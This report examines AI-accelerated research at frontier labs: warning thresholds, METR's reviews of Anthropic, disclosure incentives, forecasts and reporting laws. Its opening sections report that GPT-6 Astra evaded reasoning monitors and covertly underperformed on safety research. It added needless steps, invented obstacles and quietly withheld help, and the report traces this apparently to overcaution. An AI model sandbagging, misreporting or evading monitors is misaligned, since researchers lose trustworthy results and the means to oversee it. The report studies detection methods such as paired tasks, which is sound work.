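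The reasoning that models write out while they work has also become less dependable. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI concluded that models of this class could evade monitors that read their reasoning. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them. Overall, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Written reasoning still gives monitors a lot of information, but reasoning that shows no sign of misbehaviour is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it used to be.

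Some researchers now ask a second copy of a model to check the first one's output. One OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, says there is no real alternative, although people were still reading the code about a generation of models ago. How much the second copy helps depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. If an agent misreports 5% of its results, an unrelated reviewer that misses a tenth of those errors would leave 0.5% of all results misreported, while a reviewer with exactly the same blind spots as the agent would leave the full 5%.

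### Worse work on safety research

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had been covertly underperforming on safety research. Researchers noticed it adding needless preliminary steps, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment, according to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

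IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI tested whether its models perform differently on safety research and capabilities research. The company prepared pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content but different variable names, comments and documentation, so that one looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research. It then graded the work against a list of requirements that the model couldn't see. GPT-6 Astra met about 10% of them when the task looked like safety research and 16% when it looked like capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

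OpenAI then removed some sessions to see what might explain the gap of six percentage points:

- Without open refusals, it was 5 points.
- Without sessions in which the model also wrote that it intended to hide how little it was helping, it was 4.7 points.
- Without any session in which the model expressed even a brief ethical doubt, it was 0.75 points.

The gap is therefore closely tied to ethical doubts, though this doesn't prove that they caused it. OpenAI's simplest explanation is that the model was too cautious, which is consistent with the gap growing 50% larger when the model was told to be careful. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, but it couldn't rule out motives that never appeared in the model's written reasoning. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI couldn't identify the exact cause.

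When staff used Astra for everyday work, it explicitly decided to give less help without telling them in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of requests for ordinary capabilities research. These rates are much too low to reveal the problem by themselves, because they count only cases where the model wrote down its decision.

If an agent quietly does a poor job of testing a safety method, researchers may conclude that the method doesn't work and drop it. Meanwhile, capabilities research would continue at full speed, so the need for oversight would grow faster than researchers' ability to provide it.

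Paired tasks can uncover this behaviour without relying on the model's account of itself, and a company could run them on every new model. But OpenAI first had to suspect that something was wrong. One researcher had spent days working with Astra on a project about sabotage by AI without making progress, then switched to another model and progressed rapidly. That comparison was possible only because a model without the same fault was available.

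## Warning thresholds and the dispute over whether one was crossed

OpenAI found the fault in GPT-6 Astra's safety work partly because one researcher happened to try another model. Companies try to rely less on chance by setting warning thresholds. They decide in advance what level of a measurement will lead them to treat the risk as changed. In November 2026, Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It had told the public in August that it hadn't, and METR, which saw the private evidence, thought that answer might have been wrong.

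### What each company watches for

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" its models to improve at twice the baseline rate.
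- The pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

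OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last rewritten in April 2025, has a "High" and a "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind's framework, revised in September 2025, also has one level for acceleration and one for full automation.

| Threshold | What has to happen | Baseline | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
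| Anthropic | AI could replace the research staff, or progress doubles | Progress without significant AI help | Planned work on security, logging, alignment tests and safeguards |
| OpenAI, High | AI helps every researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | Sufficient safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of model takes a fifth of the time, for several months | Progress in 2024 | Sufficient safeguards during development too |
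| Google DeepMind | AI could replace any Google team that works on improving AI, or progress speeds up substantially | Historical rates | Stronger security, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |

OpenAI's Critical level is much harder to reach than Anthropic's threshold. METR estimates Anthropic's acceleration at 1.3 to 3 times, entirely below OpenAI's fivefold mark. OpenAI's example of that pace is one generation every four weeks, so a company would have trained at least three generations before "several months" had passed.

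Each company decides for itself whether it has met its threshold. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that outside bodies should decide, because the companies have a large commercial interest in continuing. It points out that self-improvement was the only risk category in the report on GPT-5.5 that no outside evaluator had tested. Anthropic's policy provides for at least one outside expert to review its risk reports, but the expert doesn't decide whether a threshold has been met.

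Google also uses lower "alert thresholds" to gain time before a model reaches a dangerous level. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) quotes Google's announcement that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed such a threshold for cyberattacks. The alert gives the company some warning, provided the next model doesn't go straight to the dangerous level.

Crossing a threshold now commits Anthropic to less than it once did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the first version of the company's policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't commit to following alone. It argues that if one careful company paused, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. This is a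 serious argument, but the change makes a threshold much less likely to lead to a pause.

### Forethought's proposal

An earlier proposal called for a pause if software progress reached a danger level. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (March 2025), a rough research note from Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, set that level at three times the 2020–23 pace. A company that used to take twelve months to halve the training compute it needed would then take four.

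The first of Forethought's two proposed warning signs is three years' worth of software progress in 18 months or less, plausibly because of AI. Companies would measure this every two months. Requiring such a long stretch of progress makes a fluke less likely, but one year's worth in six months would be enough if AI is very probably the cause.

The second sign is meant to catch a sudden acceleration. A company would give each new model a set of research tasks, perhaps ten, to do by itself. The tasks must be easy enough that a model capable of tripling the pace would almost certainly pass. Failing the test would then be good evidence of safety, while passing would be a reason to pause and investigate.

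A company that saw either sign would stop development unless it already had strong protections. Forethought gives priority to these:

- security that could keep a well-resourced state from stealing the model;
- alignment, containment and monitoring good enough to stop a misaligned AI from corrupting its successors;
- an outside body that must approve high-stakes decisions, including any decision to improve AI rapidly.

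It also suggests a speed limit, under which a company would work out how fast it could safely advance and promise not to go faster. A company could break the limit if it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor, though most companies could probably name such a competitor.

Anthropic's early warning, set at a doubling of the overall pace of progress, comes later than Forethought's. If training compute and better methods normally contribute equally, as in an example from Anthropic's policy, methods alone would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Forethought considers that rate of improvement dangerous. Under the same assumption, its first warning sign would appear when overall progress was 1.5 times as fast as normal.

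"Twice as fast" means something quite different for software alone than for models as a whole, although the baselines aren't identical and the comparison changes if methods account for more of the normal progress.

### How long a doubling takes to notice

Suppose a company's capability index normally gains 15 points a year, and AI then doubles the pace, adding another 15 points a year. Scores also scatter around the trend, and the standard deviation measures the typical size of this scatter. If the company waits for a score two standard deviations above the old trend, the score must be 4 points above the trend when the standard deviation is 2 points, and 10 points above when it is 5.

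| What the company wants to detect | Noise of 2 points | Noise of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| A doubled pace, with the alarm at two standard deviations | 3 months | 8 months |
| A doubled pace, with the alarm at three standard deviations | 5 months | 12 months |
| That the pace is 2 times the old one and not 1.5 times, at two standard deviations | 6 months | 16 months |

The average excess reaches the alarm level at these times. Noise can also push a score down, so a company that checked exactly then would miss a real doubling about half the time.

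A more sensitive alarm would sound sooner but also raise more false alarms. When nothing has changed, about one score in 44 lands more than two standard deviations above the trend. With twelve independent scores a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 24%. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations cuts that chance to under 2%, but the company takes 50% longer to notice a real doubling.

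The last row is closest to Anthropic's problem, because Anthropic's threshold is a doubling rather than any speed-up. Distinguishing a 2x speed-up from a 1.5x one takes twice as long as distinguishing it from no speed-up, because the trend lines separate half as quickly.

Anthropic releases models faster than this. Todd notes that Claude Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 by less than three months, and Mythos Preview arrived two months later. At one model every two months, four more models would come out during an eight-month delay, and each may have helped to make the next. The index also gets new data only when a model is released, so an alarm due in the third month would not come until the fourth.

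Forethought's 18-month measurement would take even longer if the pace barely doubled. By then the company would have trained nine models at the same rate, so the proposal needs its second sign. Anthropic's policy addresses the delay by counting a doubling Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed.

### The February report and a survey of sixteen people

The first public test in 2026 of Anthropic's thresholds for automated research concerned full automation. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, because the model couldn't easily do the job of even an entry-level researcher. Anthropic's models had already done too well on most of its autonomy tests for the tests to be useful, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

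METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, made public in May, found the section's case inadequate. The crucial survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 respondents would have chosen that answer even if they each thought the chance was 40%, so their answers could not show that the chance was very low.

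The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic told staff in the survey that it would use the results to rule the threshold in or out, and the heading above the main question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

Five people nevertheless gave a more worrying answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so METR thought Anthropic should have reported 15 answers of "unlikely" and one unclear answer. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, so it had no similar chance to find people who had underestimated the risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

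Even with a better survey, the argument would still have been flawed because it didn't account for how much research could speed up before AI could do all of it.

METR still agreed the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested the model couldn't automate research, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that it had. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's report. It recommended a larger and more neutral survey with an option such as "less than 1%". It also recommended measures that might change earlier, such as the efficiency of training methods and spending on research.

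Such an assessment can also become outdated quickly. METR began its review in March and sent Anthropic the finished version on 27 April. By then, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that neither the report nor the review covered.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

By the summer, the dispute had moved from full automation to acceleration. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covered models up to 15 July and used an updated definition of the threshold. Anthropic again concluded that it had not met the threshold.

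*Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, describes part of the evidence, a new test called CoBench. The test gives a model technical problems that Anthropic's staff had solved and asks it to find the underlying cause. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve. It estimated that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

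This is much better evidence than the February survey because it names a pass mark, so readers can see how far the models are from it. It is still a guess that 85% corresponds to replacing a research staff. Mythos 5, a newer model than Mythos Preview, scored only 50.3%, so small differences on the test may mean little.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said its leading indicators pointed to a speed-up "by less than a factor of 2". The company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, but it believed AI had become a key factor in the faster progress since then.

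Anthropic had earlier been firmer about Mythos Preview itself. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the company as "confidently" attributing the gains it could identify to human research, based on interviews with the people involved. If that was right, the jump couldn't count towards the threshold, however large it was. But people are better at remembering who had an idea than at estimating how much longer the work would have taken without AI.

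METR compared the public August report with a private version that contained more evidence. In November, it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

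According to Zinner, METR calculated from figures in the private report that progress was 1.97 times as fast as the baseline. That is less than a factor of 2, so Anthropic's public statement was literally true. But readers of the statement could not tell whether the figure was 1.97 or 1.3, and a company at 1.3 would have had much more time to prepare.

In the invented example, 1.97 times the old pace differs from a doubling by less than half a point a year, which is far too small to detect with 2 points of noise. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company hadn't crossed the threshold by 15 July. The two organisations therefore disagreed mainly about how uncertain the public answer should have sounded.

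Anthropic calls a doubling of the pace of progress a "potential early warning", so a crossing in July wouldn't have meant that the danger itself had arrived. thezvi quotes Anthropic's description of that danger as a year in which AI-driven research brings the equivalent of a 1,000-fold to 10-billion-fold increase in training compute. If the normal gain is ninefold a year, that would be about 3 to 10 years of progress in one. The lower end is only about one and a half times the pace that triggers the warning, and it is close to the top of METR's range for October.

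### What Anthropic said in November

Anthropic's position changed as it prepared to sell shares to the public. In its first filing for investors, on 26 October, it warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, Zinner reports. It also warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR's two reports came out three days later. Cotra, speaking for herself, thought they showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to ETV Bharat, the report he promised would also cover where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy, along with new safety and security measures.

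On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. In another filing the next day, it said that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian news report, also describes this change.

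These statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's future progress. The policy allows for this, and it is sensible to act on a forecast when the measurements arrive months late. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a trend. In the filing, Anthropic doesn't state which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR had also seen forecasts for future models, which Anthropic redacted from its assessment. McCandlish's promised report had not yet appeared when Anthropic made the filing, and the company said it was "evaluating the implications".

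Some of the planned protections were already under way. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (Anthropic, 2026) records that on 6 October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. The system was meant to match or exceed the combined findings of the hundreds of outsiders who look for such weaknesses for rewards.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic also postponed pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard before training. The policy's listed measures for this threshold don't include a delay, so in this respect Anthropic went beyond them.

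### Acting on an estimate

Nobody can directly measure a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and Anthropic's own estimates have varied. Thezvi notes that Anthropic's September report on Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, although the figures in its private August report had implied nearly 2.

A threshold needs a rule about uncertainty as well as a number. METR estimated from Anthropic's index that the pace had increased by a factor of 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the whole interval had to be above 2, Anthropic would not have met the threshold. If only the best estimate counted, it would have narrowly missed. If Anthropic had to act whenever it couldn't rule out a doubling, it would have met the threshold comfortably.

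The choice of rule makes a large difference. If future intervals have the same proportions, a company that acts when it can't rule out a doubling will act at an estimate of about 1.4, while a company that waits for proof of one will act at about 2.5. OpenAI took the more cautious approach to another danger in 2026, when it announced that it couldn't rule out that a model had critical cyber capabilities.

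Using the cautious rule for every safety measure would cause many false alarms. A company could use it for relatively undemanding measures, such as fuller logging, and keep a stricter rule for a long pause. Anthropic's policy already suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might trigger less demanding measures, but it sets no such thresholds for AI research.

A company that decides whether it has crossed its own threshold can also change the threshold. thezvi expects frontier companies to modify a threshold, or find a way around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. They may sometimes be right to do so, since the early definitions were rough. Writing down the baseline, the list of models and the rule about uncertainty before the next results arrive would make it easier to tell whether a new definition is more accurate or just suits the company.

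More direct tests would help, but models keep becoming too capable for them to measure well. For example, The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR couldn't give a precise time horizon for Mythos Preview because only five of its 228 test tasks would take a person 16 hours or more.

Anthropic came to rely on 16 people's opinions in February because its tests stopped working as the models approached the abilities it most needed to measure. A company can avoid this by building harder tasks while its models still fail many of the current ones, and by setting the pass mark before it sees the scores. The hardest tasks will be slow to produce because someone has to spend days or weeks on each one to find out how long it takes a person.

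## What company plans and disclosures prove, and how outsiders can check them

A pass mark set in advance would also make companies' promises easier to judge. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of having an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and an AI researcher by 2028. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met the first goal, but nobody outside the company can say what would have counted as missing it.

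### From an aim to a checked effect

Company statements about AI R&D range from hopes to results that somebody else has checked.

| Kind of statement | Example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | OpenAI wants to build an AI researcher that works under human supervision | Where the company is putting its effort |
| Forecast | Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code within six months | What a leader believes, or wants others to believe |
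| Count of activity | OpenAI's agents run for 3.1 workdays per human workday | Staff use agents heavily |
| Measured effect | Anthropic's September estimate that its models were improving at least 1.5 times as fast as before | The pace has risen, if the company's data and method are sound |
| Effect checked by outsiders | METR's estimate of 1.9 times for Anthropic | The pace has risen, even if one distrusts the company's own analysis |

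The claims are ordered by kind, regardless of how carefully they were made. A good count is better evidence than a hasty guess about an effect, such as those in Anthropic's Slack polls on productivity.

Some statements are too vague to count as any of these. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) quotes Google as reporting that its staff use AI in almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". Google's statement would be true whether AI did 5% or 95% of that work.

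Claims also tend to get stronger as people repeat them. OpenAI wrote that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays of "effort" for each human workday. In Fortune's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reported this as more than three days of research "output", but an agent can run all day without producing anything useful. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* correctly describes the figure as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers agents could replace.

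Chan and colleagues describe the 26% of research that Claude led in August as work completed "autonomously" under high-level supervision. But Anthropic's scale has a separate, higher level for autonomous work, which no measured area had reached.

### OpenAI's two goals

When the first date came, OpenAI wrote that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It published many measurements but didn't say which ones it based this claim on. Its definition of a research intern doesn't include a success rate, so a system would qualify whether it finished one well-defined task in ten or nine in ten.

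OpenAI's agents often needed human help even on tasks of four to eight hours, and they probably need it more on work that takes days. This doesn't refute the claim, since human interns need help too. But the announcement supports only the fairly modest conclusion that agents now do real research tasks with supervision. It doesn't show how much faster OpenAI's research goes. The company offers only an "impression" among its staff that agents are meaningfully speeding up progress.

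In the methods note at the end of its post, OpenAI defines "researcher" as any member of the research organisation, including some who manage projects or build infrastructure. The median researcher, who uses $600 worth of AI a day, may therefore not be a scientist. The figures also miss some use of agents because staff keep adopting new tools.

The 2028 goal is even less clear because people describe it differently. Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, called it "fully automated". OpenAI now describes a researcher that can work under human supervision. Kahn expects a system that sets its own research questions and needs less human input than today's systems. In March 2028, OpenAI could have a system that fits the company's current description but not Bellan's.

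OpenAI could prevent this argument by publishing a test now. For example, outside researchers might choose 100 projects that would each take a skilled person a month, and the system would have to finish 80 of them without help. Such a test would be expensive, but a smaller one would measure the system's success rate much less precisely. If the system finished 80 out of 100, its true success rate would probably lie between 71% and 87%. If it finished 16 out of 20, the range would be 58% to 92%.

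### Reasons to overstate and to understate

Frontier companies have reasons to make progress sound fast, because they need investors to pay for computing power and they compete for researchers who want to work at the leading company. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that sceptics among the 25 researchers interviewed made this point, saying that companies answer to investors rather than to reviewers, as academics do.

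A stock-market listing strengthens the temptation, but it also makes false statements riskier because investors can sue over them. Lawyers therefore have good reason to list even unlikely dangers in a filing. Anthropic's warning to investors that it might soon meet its threshold could partly reflect this caution.

Companies also have reasons to make progress sound slow. A dramatic figure could alarm the public or lead to regulation, and crossing a threshold brings duties that cost money. In August, Anthropic said the speed-up was below a factor of 2 when its private figures implied 1.97, which was accurate but somewhat reassuring. A more serious worry is that a company could go through an intelligence explosion without the public ever knowing. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August to join METR, thinks this could happen, according to Business Standard's *Another Anthropic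 researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (2026).

A statement is strong evidence if the company would have been unlikely to make it were it false. In terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if true ÷ chance of the statement if false)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is greatly speeding up a company's research, and the company then announces that it is. If the company would say so 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it wasn't, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5, and the probability rises to 60%. Suppose the company instead makes an awkward admission, which it would make 30% of the time if AI were greatly speeding up its research and 3% of the time if it weren't. The odds then rise tenfold, and the probability rises to 91%.

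By this reasoning, OpenAI's disclosure of how often people had to rescue its agents deserves more weight than its report of "strong progress" towards its 2028 goal. Claims of danger are harder to judge, because a company that says its AI is alarmingly good at research is also advertising it.

Some people at these companies want rules that would make hiding progress harder. OpenAI says the law should require it and its competitors to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement publicly. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark co-wrote the September paper by Chan and colleagues, which calls for standardised reporting to governments. Kahn reports that Pachocki also wants the companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory, with outside auditors to enforce them. This is some evidence that the companies don't want to hide their progress, but supporting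 a rule in principle commits a company to little until the rule is written.

### How company forecasts have turned out

In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores public predictions, counts this as a miss. The prediction was clearly wrong for the industry, since Google put AI's share of its new code at 50% around the end of 2025. At Anthropic, Amodei's company, Claude's share of merged code passed 80% by May 2026, and leaders' estimates that included scripts reached 90%. So he was roughly right about Anthropic, but most of a year too early.

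This fits a pattern in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which scored forecasts from the previous 18 months. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Things they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18 months. AI experts expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most.

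Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

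Other records of AI predictions show mixed accuracy. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a one-year survey. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. The clearest miss was on a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 points too low. AI Forecast Ledger had settled five predictions by August 2026 and found only one correct. The failed predictions include Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. But the site collects the most prominent predictions, so it probably includes the most extreme ones.

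If Todd's pattern held for OpenAI's second goal, the 18 months from September 2026 to March 2028 would become 18 to 54 months, and the AI researcher would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031. This is a rough guide, because the pattern comes from shorter forecasts, most of them about benchmarks or revenue. Leaders who predict benchmark scores well may still misjudge how much AI speeds up their own research.

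On that narrower question, the companies were more accurate than many outsiders in 2026. thezvi points out that METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic matched what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying, although METR's staff had not expected that result.

### What researchers inside and outside the companies expect

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier companies, and nine were academics. Twenty named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, though 16 interviews included technical doubts about an intelligence explosion.

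Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating their work through steady improvement. Academics more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would overcome. One doctoral student argued that it would be hard to train a model to produce revolutionary ideas because nobody can reliably recognise one in advance. Both groups tended to think that carrying out research would be easier to automate than having good ideas, but disagreed about how much easier.

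The split has several possible explanations. Company researchers had seen progress at first hand and watched earlier objections fail. If that explains their confidence, outsiders should move towards their view. But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, which encourage them to discuss it. If that is the reason, their agreement is much weaker evidence. Interviewees said academics face pressure too, because universities reward criticism and anyone who raises an intelligence explosion there risks looking like a crackpot.

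We can't tell from the interviews which of these explanations is right. METR's later work at Anthropic at least partly supports the first, because a group of sceptical outsiders changed their minds after seeing the company's data.

The interviews also give evidence about how long outsiders will be able to see what AI can do. Twenty researchers gave a clear answer about whether companies would release models that could substantially speed up AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected public release. (The paper's abstract uses a broader count, in which 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for themselves.) The most common reason for expecting companies to keep models internal was that releasing them would also help rivals. Another was that computing power used to serve customers can't go to research.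 The main reason to expect release was that companies have to show investors growing revenue.

These numbers don't represent the whole field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts and recommendations. One author devised the categories, and Claude sorted the interviewees' positions for the charts. The interviews took place just before the acceleration that METR later measured, so some of the sceptics may have changed their minds since.

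### Each company picks its own numbers

Anthropic compares its code output with 2024, OpenAI compares its experiments with every month since January 2025, and Google gave a share of new code for a single quarter. All three figures may be accurate, but nobody can use them to rank the companies. Each company also chooses when to publish, so it can wait for a month with favorable figures.

A company that can choose which measure to publish can report an impressive figure even if nothing has changed. Suppose it tracks ten unrelated measures of research output, and each typically moves up or down by 20% a year through chance alone. On average, the best of the ten will rise by about 31%. If the company publishes only that one, readers will see a large improvement and have no way to know about the other nine.

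A company could remove most of this problem by publishing a fixed set of figures on fixed dates, including any that got worse. If it drops a figure, it should explain why. There can be honest reasons. For example, AI's share of code stops being a useful measure once it is close to 100%.

In October 2026, Sarma and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, found that "no systematic reporting exists" on three basic quantities:

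- the automation share;
- how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs;
- how much of the improvement in models comes from ideas that AI generated.

Anthropic's automation index addresses the first of these, but Anthropic chose the weights itself and no other company has to use them. For the second, outsiders have had only fragmentary information, such as the rough upper limit implied by Anthropic's figures on safety research. The third matters most for recursive self-improvement, and companies have published the least about it.

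### What the laws require

Three sets of rules bear on this, and none of them would produce those numbers.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, comes closest to covering AI that companies use internally. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that includes how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But the law doesn't require developers to report the automation share, uplift or acceleration, so a company could send a summary concluding that the risk was low without including any of these measures.

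New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. A company would not have to report that its research pace had doubled, because faster research alone isn't a safety incident.

The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, deals with automated research more directly. Signatories have to consider a model's ability to automate AI R&D when they look for large-scale risks, and they report their assessments to the European Commission's AI Office. These assessments cover what a model could do, not how much of the company's research it actually does. The main report is also tied to putting a model on the European market, so a company might never have to file one for a model it kept for its own research.

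Chan and colleagues reached a similar verdict in September, finding that mandatory reporting rules either cover internal AI R&D inadequately or don't specify which indicators companies must report. They propose that companies regularly give governments and auditors three kinds of information. The first, such as how a company divides its research spending among people, experiments and agents, would help them judge whether an intelligence explosion is likely. The second, such as AI's share of research contributions and the growth in training efficiency, would help them detect the start of one. The third concerns oversight, including how a company decides to give research agents a wider role, and any incidents involving them.

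### Definitions, confidential reports and industry totals

Common definitions would be the easiest improvement. If every company used the same list of tasks, levels of independence and starting date, their automation shares would at least measure the same thing. But precise definitions can miss what people care about. A forecaster told Field and colleagues that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger it stands for. Research also changes, so a definition from 2026 might exclude much of what agents do in 2028. A standards body would have to revise the list regularly and ask companies to recalculate old figures so that they remain comparable with new ones.

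Some figures are too sensitive to publish. In March, Chan and colleagues recommended that governments set up confidential reporting for four of their metrics: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI subverts research, how computing power is divided, and the share of research spending that goes to computing. A year earlier, METR had similarly advised the US government to measure how automated R&D is at leading American developers.

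Confidential reports can inform officials without helping competitors, but the public has to trust those officials. Governments also need people who can tell a good figure from a misleading one. The European Commission has hired METR and other outside specialists to help its regulators spot signs of AI escaping human oversight, according to The Irish Times' *'You should freak out'* (2026). If a government depends on a few outside experts to read the reports, the same small group could end up both checking the companies and advising the regulator.

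Governments could publish industry totals instead of each company's figures, but if only two companies report, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. An average can also hide one company's much faster progress. If three companies are improving their models 1.1 times as fast as before and a fourth is improving them three times as fast, the average is about 1.6, which makes the fourth look much less alarming than it is. The government would need to see the individual figures, and it could publish the highest one without naming the company.

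Reporting rules should also avoid punishing honesty. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which includes a call for more public visibility into automated AI R&D, says a policy shouldn't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies. Rules that apply only to a company that admits crossing its own threshold would do so, because they reward companies for interpreting the evidence late or in their own favor. Requiring every frontier company to report the same figures would avoid this problem. Provided that companies already collect most of the data, little would be lost if automated research turned out to be less important than people fear.

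### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can check figures that a company would never publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that METR ran in those months with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and shared private information about how staff used AI and how fast progress was. Involving several companies at once makes it harder for any of them to choose a flattering standard of comparison.

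The later study of Anthropic went deeper. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that over eleven weeks METR got more information than it had expected, though not unrestricted access. Evaluators who stay inside a company, as Anthropic plans, could go further. They could ask for last month's figures as well as the ones the company had prepared, and they would notice if the company changed a measure without saying so.

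A shortage of qualified people seriously limits outside assessment. Assessing one company for eleven weeks every quarter would occupy a team for 44 weeks a year, so covering five frontier companies would take five full teams. Hiring is a bigger obstacle than money. METR's *Updates* record that it raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* The people who know most about frontier research mostly work for the companies.

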